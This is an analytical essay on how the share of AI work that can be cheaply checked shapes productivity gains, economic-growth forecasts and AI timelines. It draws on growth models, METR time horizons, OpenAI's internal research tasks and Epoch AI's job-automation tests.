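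Suppose an AI model gets 10 outputs in 100 wrong and an AI checker catches 80% of mistakes, so two wrong outputs get through. Then suppose that five of the ten mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. The checker misses all five and catches four of the other five, so six wrong outputs get through. A firm that had tested the checker only on mistakes its staff invented might still believe that the checker caught 80%.

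An AI checker will probably miss some of the same errors as the AI that did the work. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, but that result doesn't show how much to discount an AI checker's approvals. A firm can measure the problem by having experts examine a random sample of the outputs that its AI checker approved. It should do the same with outputs that its human reviewers approved, because people with the same training also tend to miss the same errors.

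Formal proofs avoid part of this problem, because the proof checker follows fixed rules and doesn't share a language model's misunderstandings. But if one model writes both the program and the specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the checker will accept the proof.

### More output for the same number of checkers

Work can also go unchecked when each check is cheap, if there is too much of it. Gan gives a formula for the fraction of outputs that somebody or something checks:

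checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)

Here m is the fraction that machines can check, V is the human time available for checking, κ is the human time needed per output, and G is the number of outputs. The checked share can't exceed 100%.

In Gan's example, machines check 20% of outputs and people have time to check half of the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If AI doubles the number of outputs and no more people are available, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. If machines could check everything, the share would stay at 100%.

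If there are 100 outputs at the start, the number checked rises from 60 to 80 and the number unchecked rises from 40 to 120. To bring the checked share back to 60% without more people, machines would have to check about 47% of outputs instead of 20%. The formula treats all outputs alike, but reviewers who can tell which outputs are riskiest can check those first, so harm need not rise in proportion when the checked share falls from 60% to 40%.

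Gan looked for this pressure at ICLR, a large conference on AI research. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, which counts against the idea that human capacity is fixed. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their verdicts. A conference could therefore keep checking the same share of papers while checking each one less thoroughly. These figures don't establish that AI caused the change.

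### Training future checkers

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. An accountant who has prepared hundreds of ledgers knows where to look for mistakes. If AI takes over the preparation, new accountants may never learn this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the missing junior loop. In its simplified model, experience eventually settles at a level proportional to how much people practice, so halving practice would halve experience and double the cost of checking. A $30 check would then cost $60, which is over a $50 budget.

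The effect would take years to appear. Gan models the number of senior evaluators as

seniors next year = (1 − δ) × seniors this year + newly promoted juniors

where δ is the fraction of seniors who leave each year. Suppose it takes ten years to become senior, firms suddenly halve their intake of juniors, and 3.3% of seniors leave each year, the rate in one of Gan's scenarios. For ten years the number of seniors doesn't change. After 20 years it has fallen by 14%, on its way to an eventual fall of 50%. Raising the intake again would also take ten years to have any effect.

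There is some evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but much less evidence that this has damaged anyone's judgement. Gan cites a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. Another study, by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer people. As with the job-postings evidence, remote work may explain part of these declines. Gan says that nobody has tested the delayed effect on evaluators.

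Firms could replace some of the lost practice. A trainee could search old accounts for mistakes that an experienced colleague already knows, and find out after each attempt whether they had found them. This might teach judgement faster than preparing accounts, since most real ledgers contain few serious mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu include simulated practice in their model as a remedy, but they doubt that it can teach people to handle problems nobody has seen before.

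### Signs of a rise or fall

An estimator could track changes in the checkable share by repeating the earlier sample of real checks every year or two, with the same task types and threshold. The ratio should still use human working time, because otherwise it would rise whenever models got faster.

| Measurement | Sign of a rising share | Sign of a falling share |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed to reach a fixed reliability | Falls | Rises |
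| Mistakes in work that an AI judge approved | No more than in work that experts approved | More, and experts have to review the work again |
| Deliberate mistakes that newly qualified staff catch | As many as earlier recruits caught, or more | Fewer with each year's recruits |
| Expert pay per hour of checking, compared with other pay | Rises more slowly than experts' checking speed | Rises faster than experts' checking speed |

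Review time is informative only if the estimator also counts missed mistakes, because a tired reviewer who skims will look efficient. The estimator can tell faster checking from careless checking by adding a few known mistakes to the sample. A growing queue of outputs waiting for review shows that reviewers are falling behind, which could lower the share of work that gets checked, but each task may take no longer to check than before.

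Insurance could provide another sign. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini expects firms to compete on their willingness to accept liability for AI's work. If insurers began to cover AI-prepared tax returns at a low price without requiring human review, they would presumably have found a cheap way to judge the risk. But the price would also depend on how much a mistake costs, so a low premium for routine letters would be weak evidence that they are easy to check.

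## What the share implies for economic growth

The simplest way to turn a share of work into a growth forecast is to multiply it by the amount that AI saves on that work:

productivity gain = share of GDP affected × average cost saving

If AI affects tasks that account for 10% of GDP and cuts their cost by 20%, the economy can produce about 2% more with the same labour and capital. This gain in total factor productivity (TFP) follows from a version of Hulten's theorem, which is accurate for small changes. When a large share of work becomes very cheap, the remaining work limits output, and a forecaster also needs to know how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

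### Acemoglu's forecast

In 2024 Acemoglu used the rule to forecast AI's effect on the US economy over ten years. He began with the exposed fifth of the wage bill and assumed that firms would find AI profitable for only 23% of it in that time, which left 4.6% of GDP. He then separated the easy-to-learn tasks (3.3% of GDP) from the hard ones (1.3%) and gave the hard ones about a quarter of the saving:

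0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 = 0.0052

Acemoglu's own total, from unrounded inputs, is 0.53%, or about 0.05% a year.

The 14.4% comes from experiments in which AI tools cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so total costs fall by about half as much. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), describes one of these experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group took an average of 17 minutes, compared with 27 for the others, and got higher grades.

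Sorting tasks into easy and hard has little effect on the forecast. The gain would be 0.66% if every affected task were easy and 0.17% if every one were hard. The 23% matters much more, because the gain would be about 2.3% if firms used AI for all the exposed work with the same savings.

### Newer inputs

AI progress has made both the 23% and the 14.4% out of date. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one job. Firms can now pay per use for a general-purpose model. The 14.4% reflects early chatbots that helped people with short tasks, whereas current models can often complete tasks that would take a professional several hours.

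The table shows the recalculated gain if a person only reviews the AI's work, and does so in a quarter of the time the work originally took. This ratio is close to the one measured for professional documents. Labour costs fall by 75%, which lowers total costs by about 40%. The last row uses the larger exposed share of pay from Bouquet and Sheffi's data.

| Inputs | Share of GDP affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
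|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's, with every task easy | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Same tasks; a person only reviews | 4.6% | 40% | 1.8% |
| All of Acemoglu's exposed tasks; a person only reviews | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Larger exposed share; a person only reviews | 41% | 40% | 16% |

The last row is about 1.5% a year, roughly 30 times Acemoglu's forecast. It is an optimistic calculation for models that can do these tasks, not a forecast, because it assumes that the AI's work is always good enough after one review and that every firm uses the AI.

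Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* applies the same rule to 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, AI reduced the time by 80% on average. If the whole US economy adopted AI over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. TFP would grow by only about an extra 1.1 points a year, because part of the gain in output per worker comes from firms investing in more equipment. The calculation assumes that the models don't improve, so the gains could be larger with later models.

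Claude's time estimates are only moderately accurate. For 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times, they correlated at 0.44 with the actual times. The developers' own estimates did only slightly better, at 0.50, although the developers knew much more about the work. Anthropic (2026) later allowed for tasks on which Claude fails, which cut the estimated gain from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.0.

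Neither figure includes time spent checking the output after the conversation ends. If a task takes 20% of its original time with Claude and checking adds another 27%, as in GDPval, the worker still spends 47% of the original time. By Anthropic's method, that would cut the 1.8 points to about 0.8, even if Claude never failed. Some people check the work during the conversation, so the 1.8 points may fall by less.

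### The bottleneck formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With σ near 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road. With σ below 1, every task is essential, and an unlimited supply of some tasks can't produce unlimited output.

Suppose the economy consists of equally important tasks, people do all of them, and total output is

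Y = (average of y^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where y is the amount of each task that gets done. AI then makes a share s of the tasks free.

1. At the start, each task gets one unit of labour and y is 1 everywhere, so Y is also 1.
2. The free tasks become unlimited. The power (σ − 1)/σ is negative when σ is below 1, so an infinite y adds zero to the average.
3. The workers move to the remaining tasks, which make up a share 1 − s. Each of these now gets 1/(1 − s) units of labour.
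4. Output becomes ((1 − s) × (1/(1 − s))^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)), which simplifies to

maximum output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The maximum assumes that AI's work costs nothing, including the checking. If a person still has to spend a fraction r of the original time on each automated task, output is instead

output = (s × r^(1 − σ) + 1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level. The last column uses an r of 0.25.

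| Share automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 3.3 |

Even in the 15% row, multiplying output by 1.4 over ten years would add more than three percentage points a year to growth, far above Acemoglu's forecast. With review, the addition would be about 1.6 points.

Once AI does most of the work, the time spent on checking affects output more than σ does. If AI automates 90% of tasks and reviewing each one takes a quarter of the time the task originally took, output rises 3.3 times if σ is 0.5 and 3.1 times if σ is near 0. Automating every task would raise output only fourfold, because review time limits the whole economy just as it limits a single professional. Cutting review to a twentieth of the original task time would raise that limit to 20 times.

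Several other assumptions also make the maximum too high: workers move to new tasks at once, they are as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, and the remaining tasks never run short of buildings, machines or materials. Other assumptions make it too low, because the formula leaves out new products, improvements in the tasks that people still do, and faster research. In the formula, all tasks are equally important, so s should be a share of pay, not of task statements.

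Anthropic's estimate implicitly assumes that σ in the same formula is 1, the value at which bottlenecks disappear. Anthropic measures gains on a logarithmic scale, which is correct for that value. On this scale, an 80% time saving counts as 1.61, about twice as much as in Acemoglu's sum. If σ were 0.5, the estimate of 1.8 points a year would fall to about 1.3, and if σ were near 0, to about 0.9.

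### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, based mainly on studies of how easily machines substitute for workers. One review of these studies reports an average of 0.3, while two recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, so the value for a fixed division of tasks should be lower.

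Their other evidence is spending on computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on it as the price fell. But those computers mostly followed fixed procedures. AI that can write a contract or diagnose a fault may substitute for more kinds of work, so the evidence supports a range for σ better than exactly 0.3.

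Jones and Tonetti use this value to estimate how much GDP would rise if AI made whole categories of work infinitely productive. Software is among the easiest products to check, but it accounts for only about 2% of GDP. Making it free would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if σ were 0.3. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

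Those gains are smaller than the ones in the table because Jones and Tonetti assume workers stay in the same tasks. Suppose capital, cognitive labour and other labour each account for a third of GDP. If all cognitive workers moved to the other labour tasks and capital stayed the same, the gain would be about 48%. So the gain depends on σ and on whether a displaced analyst can become a useful nurse or electrician.

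In an earlier model, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that bottlenecks can restrain growth, but that growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti extend this work with US data since 1950. They conclude that automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks firms automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic".

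They then simulate the future with machines improving at two speeds. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business as a whole, annual growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income is a sign that the model leaves out physical limits, but the simulation shows that growth can be very fast even when σ is below 1.

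Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Coey (2026) thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect less growth than AI researchers do (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*).

### Work that growth can do without

A low σ makes every task essential, which may be too pessimistic. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising without limit. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work includes producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, and that supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality, design and judicial work.

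In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work and leaves some supplementary work to people. Output then grows as fast as computing power, whatever happens to the work people still do. Wages remain positive, but a worker can't earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The uncheckable tasks therefore don't all matter equally for growth. Suppose 20% of work is too hard to check for anyone to trust AI with it. The rest of the economy can grow without that work if it is all hand-made pottery and hotel hospitality, but if it includes deciding which power stations to build, it can limit everything else. Much of the bottleneck work on Restrepo's list, including science and decision-making, is also hard to check.

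Restrepo assumes, rather than shows, that AI will overcome this difficulty. In the model, AI can do every kind of work without human guidance, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. The model describes where such an economy would end up, which could be far in the future. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the world's present computing capacity, although AI might do many jobs with much less computing than a brain uses.

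### Research and new products

Acemoglu's forecast counts savings on work that people already do. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, new products, and faster scientific research. Critics object that these are some of the main ways earlier technologies raised growth. Acemoglu thought AI was unlikely to produce large scientific advances within ten years, and that some of its new products, such as manipulative advertising, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

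The second argument is about welfare, so it doesn't justify a low forecast for GDP. The first is weaker now, because AI systems have since produced major mathematical results and take a growing part in research, though an advance in mathematics may take a long time to affect output. Even leaving out AI's effect on research, other economists have got larger figures from Acemoglu's method. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated an extra 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

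People who expect much faster growth usually count research among the work AI will automate. Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and two co-authors model a loop in which AI improves the software and hardware that produce better AI. Autor points out that their model sets σ at 1 within each sector, an assumption that removes bottlenecks. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and researchers at Epoch AI, have argued that explosive growth is possible if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

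Acemoglu may have changed his position somewhat since 2024. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that he was one of more than 200 people who signed a letter in July calling for research on an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". A transformation of that size would far exceed a gain of half a percent, though signing the letter is not the same as publishing a new forecast.

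### Forecasts and the economy so far

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the share of tasks and the gain in GDP for each path. The last column applies the bottleneck formula with σ near 0.

| Scenario | Tasks that use AI | Gain in GDP by 2030 | Maximum gain, σ near 0 |
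|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 14% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% | About 50% |

All three gains are below the formula's lowest maximum, partly because displaced workers in this model have to search for other jobs. In the extreme scenario, nearly 12% of the workforce is unemployed. The formula assumes that everyone moves to a new job immediately, so it is a poor guide to a transition that takes only four years.

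Adoption data show that people use AI in many occupations, but not how much of those occupations' work AI does. By late 2025, Anthropic had found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appeared in the records, but one of them takes up most of their day. People used Claude for half of microbiologists' tasks, but not for the laboratory work that takes most of their time. A task also counts once enough people anywhere use Claude for it, even if most workers in the occupation never do.

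US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to *Understanding AI and productivity* by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. AI may have contributed, but the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, and at about the same time as a rise in new businesses and job changes. The figure doesn't show which forecast is right, because the 0.05 points a year that Acemoglu forecasts would be too small to detect in it, and the larger forecasts mostly depend on adoption that hasn't happened yet. If growth stayed above 4% for several years, Acemoglu's forecast would be very hard to defend.

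Company profits are a less direct test of productivity gains. If every accounting firm cuts its costs by a third, competition may pass most of the saving to clients through lower prices, and profits could stay flat while productivity rises. Firms may also have to pay for reorganisation before they benefit, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Flat profits, or high profits at a few firms, would therefore be weak evidence about whether productivity had risen a lot.

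### How much depends on the checkable share

Anthropic's first estimate implies about 20 times as much TFP growth as Acemoglu's forecast, mostly because it assumes a larger saving on each affected task. An 80% time saving on about 11% of work would produce the estimated gain of 1.8 points a year for ten years. That share of work is about 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6%. The saving is about six times his 27% by Anthropic's logarithmic measure, or about three times without the logarithm. Acemoglu's lower saving for hard tasks accounts for only another factor of 1.25.

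Besides the last of these factors, checkability also affects which tasks firms hand over and how much time they save after review. If the checkable share is only around 15%, the choice of σ matters little, since the maximum gain rises only from about 18% to 38% as σ goes from near 0 to 0.5. Doubling the share to 30% has a larger effect, raising the maximum at σ = 0.5 to about 104%. At a share of 90%, the same change in σ multiplies the maximum by ten, but only if people hardly need to check anything.

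Growth forecasts also disagree because they assume different rates of machine improvement, as two simulations by Jones and Tonetti show. Both simulations set σ at 0.3, include research, and consider the same possibilities for how much work AI can never do. They differ only in how fast machines improve, yet growth is about 2.5% in 2075 in the slower one and nearly 10% in 2040 in the faster one. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether 3% of tasks always need people or AI eventually does everything. Forecasts for the next few decades therefore depend more on how quickly work becomes cheap to automate and check than on whether the last few percent ever does.

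## What the share implies for AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many timelines extend a trend in benchmark scores. One argument that these timelines are too short depends on the checkable share.

1. Training works best on tasks whose outputs a computer can check cheaply.
2. Much valuable work consists of other tasks.
3. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are cheap to check.
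4. Progress on benchmarks therefore overstates progress towards AI that can do most jobs.

Karpathy supports the first step of this argument and thinks AI may surpass even the best human experts at verifiable tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) supports the third step. It argues that forecasters have been "searching under the streetlight" by tracking whatever benchmarks can easily measure, and that treating a job as a single task leads to "overly aggressive timelines".

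Neither of them thinks hard-to-check work is permanently out of AI's reach, so the argument is about a delay, and a forecaster has to estimate its length.

### Do skills carry over to other work?

If models could apply what they learn from checkable tasks to all other tasks, the delay would be short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements of what AI can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update's two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

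The models are improving at the first task, though. METR rates designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being useful to METR. Two tasks are also very little evidence about judgement in general, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

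Larger benchmarks that rely on human judges show more progress. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to about 16% in less than a year. On GDPval, experts judged GPT-5's work at least as good as a professional's 39% of the time, and Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals. If none of the progress on checkable tasks carried over to other work, these scores should have risen much more slowly.

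However, developers may also have trained these models on similar documents and designs, using model judges to score them, so we can't tell from the rising scores how much of the improvement came from practice on mathematics and code. A cleaner test would take two copies of one model and give only one extra training on checkable tasks. Experts would then compare the copies' work on other tasks without knowing which copy produced it.

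### Turning a gap into a delay

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, offer a way to estimate the delay. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. If the horizon for harder-to-check work is shorter but grows at the same rate, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

For example, a horizon one-eighth as long is three doublings behind, which is a delay of a year. The table applies the formula to two gaps that METR has measured.

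| Comparison | Size of gap | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes that pass tests, against changes that maintainers would merge | 50 minutes against 8 | 2.6 | 11 months |
| METR's main tasks, against using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 months |

The first gap comes from the standard used to check the software changes, since the changes themselves were the same. The second gap is larger, but checkability probably doesn't explain it, because a program can usually check whether an agent filled in a form or moved a file correctly. Models can evidently be far behind on a skill that is easy to check.

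Equal growth is plausible for computer use, where Epoch AI reports that the horizon has been growing about as fast as the main one. For maintainers' judgements, METR has weak evidence of slower growth. If growth is slower there, the delay would get longer each year, and the table would understate it.

### Does only AI research matter?

The second step of the argument concerns all valuable work, but timelines may depend mostly on one small part of it, AI research. If AI can speed up that research, researchers may find ways to train models on hard-to-check work much sooner. The checkable share of nursing or law would then have little effect on timelines.

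Some forecasters use milestones that don't require an estimate for the whole economy. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone depends only on software, where checks are better than in almost any other field.

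There is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In an assessment of Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

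Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

AI research includes hard-to-check work as well as code. A test suite can check a program that runs an experiment, but it can take months to find out whether the experiment was worth running. If AI did half of the research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. It would go much faster only if AI also helped choose research directions and interpret results.

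### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real assignments inside the company, which are a better guide to AI research than a benchmark. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human help. The last column is calculated from those estimates, treating the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long and assuming that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time task length doubles.

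| Month in 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | About 54 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | About 2 hours 20 minutes |

The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, only slightly slower than the four months for METR's original tasks. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the models. The agents improved faster than the table suggests if researchers gave them harder work as trust grew, and more slowly if researchers learned which tasks suit agents.

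The agents were much further behind in their level of performance. OpenAI found that its models perform worse on tasks from employees than on METR's easier and more verifiable tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. If OpenAI's agents had a horizon of exactly 16 hours on that set, their horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes on real research tasks would be about 11 months behind, assuming horizons double every four months.

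A slower growth rate would matter far more than this gap. Starting from 2 hours 20 minutes, agents' time horizon would have to double about six times to reach tasks that take a person a month. That would take a little over two and a half years at the recent rate, or just over five years if the horizon doubled every ten months.

Success also varied widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for users.

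Checkability does not explain this difference well, and if anything it should have favoured the serving code. An engineer can measure that code's speed in words per second and compare its outputs with those of a slower version known to be correct. Monitoring is harder to check, because a clean report could mean that the run was healthy or that the agent missed a fault.

The 79% may partly reflect how rarely runs go wrong. If four runs in five had no problem, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 80% of the time. An agent can't succeed at serving code by giving a default answer, because it has to write something that works in a large system, often at the highest speed the hardware allows. The difficulty of the work probably matters more here than how easily it can be checked.

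To separate the two, OpenAI could record how long a reviewer takes to judge each task, alongside its existing estimate of how long a human would take to do it. It could then compare success rates for tasks of the same length that differ in how long they take to review. Without that comparison, the gap between 79% and 25% is weak evidence for either side of the timelines argument.

### Do benchmarks select for checkable work?

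The third step of the argument has better support. METR designed its earlier tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with "clear success criteria". This makes results easy to reproduce but leaves out assignments where a worker first has to find out what the client wants. Epoch AI attributes the problem to the need to run benchmarks quickly and often.

In Epoch AI's main example, models matched experts on GDPval, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. The example doesn't fit the argument perfectly, because GDPval's tasks are unusually well specified but not especially cheap to check. Slow adoption and the cost of reviewing AI's work could also explain the muted effects.

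The article therefore describes an attempt to automate part of a real job, with 30 to 60 minutes spent on each of three tasks that Epoch AI's staff had done. It then forecasts when AI will do each task well enough to use. The table's second column is a judgement based on the task descriptions.

| Task | Ease of checking | Result in early 2026 | 50% chance of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web version of a complex economic model | Fairly easy: compare it with the original | It worked, but it gave wrong predictions and lacked some features | Late 2027 |
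| Move an article from Google Docs to two websites | Easy: compare the copies | An agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Hard: readers judge style, accuracy and interest | The writer would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

The hardest task to check has the latest forecast date, as the argument predicts. But AI did worst at moving the article, which takes a person about two hours and needs almost no judgement. The forecast dates are also close together, with the article only about a year behind the web interface, although one person's guesses about three tasks can't establish a typical delay.

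Money could explain some of that year. Epoch AI points out that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives roughly nine times as much total pay for software as for writing. AI companies would therefore have a reason to work on coding first even if writing were equally easy to check.

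In the writing test, Claude Opus 4.5 also got about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, more help than most benchmarks allow. But many of its problems came from graphs, data analysis and not knowing the writer's preferences. Better coding skills and longer memory would fix many of these problems without anyone having to define good writing.

Even success on all three tasks wouldn't automate the job. If AI prepared better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the staff would spend more effort asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks can't measure this shift, which may be a bigger reason than the cost of checking that benchmarks overstate progress towards automating whole jobs.

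### Mathematics as a hard case

AI has proved major results in mathematics, and a computer can check some of the proofs line by line. But many of the world's leading mathematicians think this success leaves out the main purpose of their work. Mathematics may therefore not be among the first jobs that AI takes over completely, even though some of its results are easy to check.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook.

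A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that anyone has learned anything from the proof. The mathematicians are concerned about a problem similar to the one that arises when AI makes polished writing easy to produce. A solved problem used to be good evidence of insight because people could rarely solve one without it. It is weaker evidence when a model can produce many solutions that nobody has studied.

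Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In his reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that understanding is the true value of mathematics but argues that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups (a catalogue of basic building blocks in algebra) fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians may have to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

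Timelines for AI in mathematics depend on what the buyer wants. An engineer who only needs to know whether a formula is correct can use a checked proof immediately, but a university may also want new methods and well-trained students, which no proof checker can assess. Forecasters who define success as proving theorems will therefore give a much earlier date than those who define it as doing a mathematician's whole job.

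Mathematics also counts against part of the argument for longer timelines, because it suggests that AI can learn some kinds of judgement from checkable outcomes. To find a difficult proof, a model has to choose a promising approach and abandon others before the result is clear. Those choices are hard to check one at a time, but training can reward them when the finished proof is correct. This works only for judgement that affects the final score, so a model could get very good at choosing an approach and still explain it badly.

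### What the forecasts define

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ partly because people define the term differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a low threshold for what he calls minimal AGI, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later.

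Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a far more demanding definition, under which an AI system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI can cost up to five times as much as human labour. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, in April and May.

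| Forecast | What AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Median expert | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster | Same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under this assumption gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050, though medians from a survey don't combine exactly.

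A simple model shows how the checkable share would move these dates. Suppose that at the end of 2026 AI can do all the checkable non-physical tasks and none of the others. After that, the number of tasks it can't do halves at regular intervals. The time until AI reaches a milestone is then

time = h × log₂((1 − c) / (1 − f))

where c is the checkable share of non-physical tasks, f is the share that the milestone requires, and h is the time it takes for the remaining tasks to halve.

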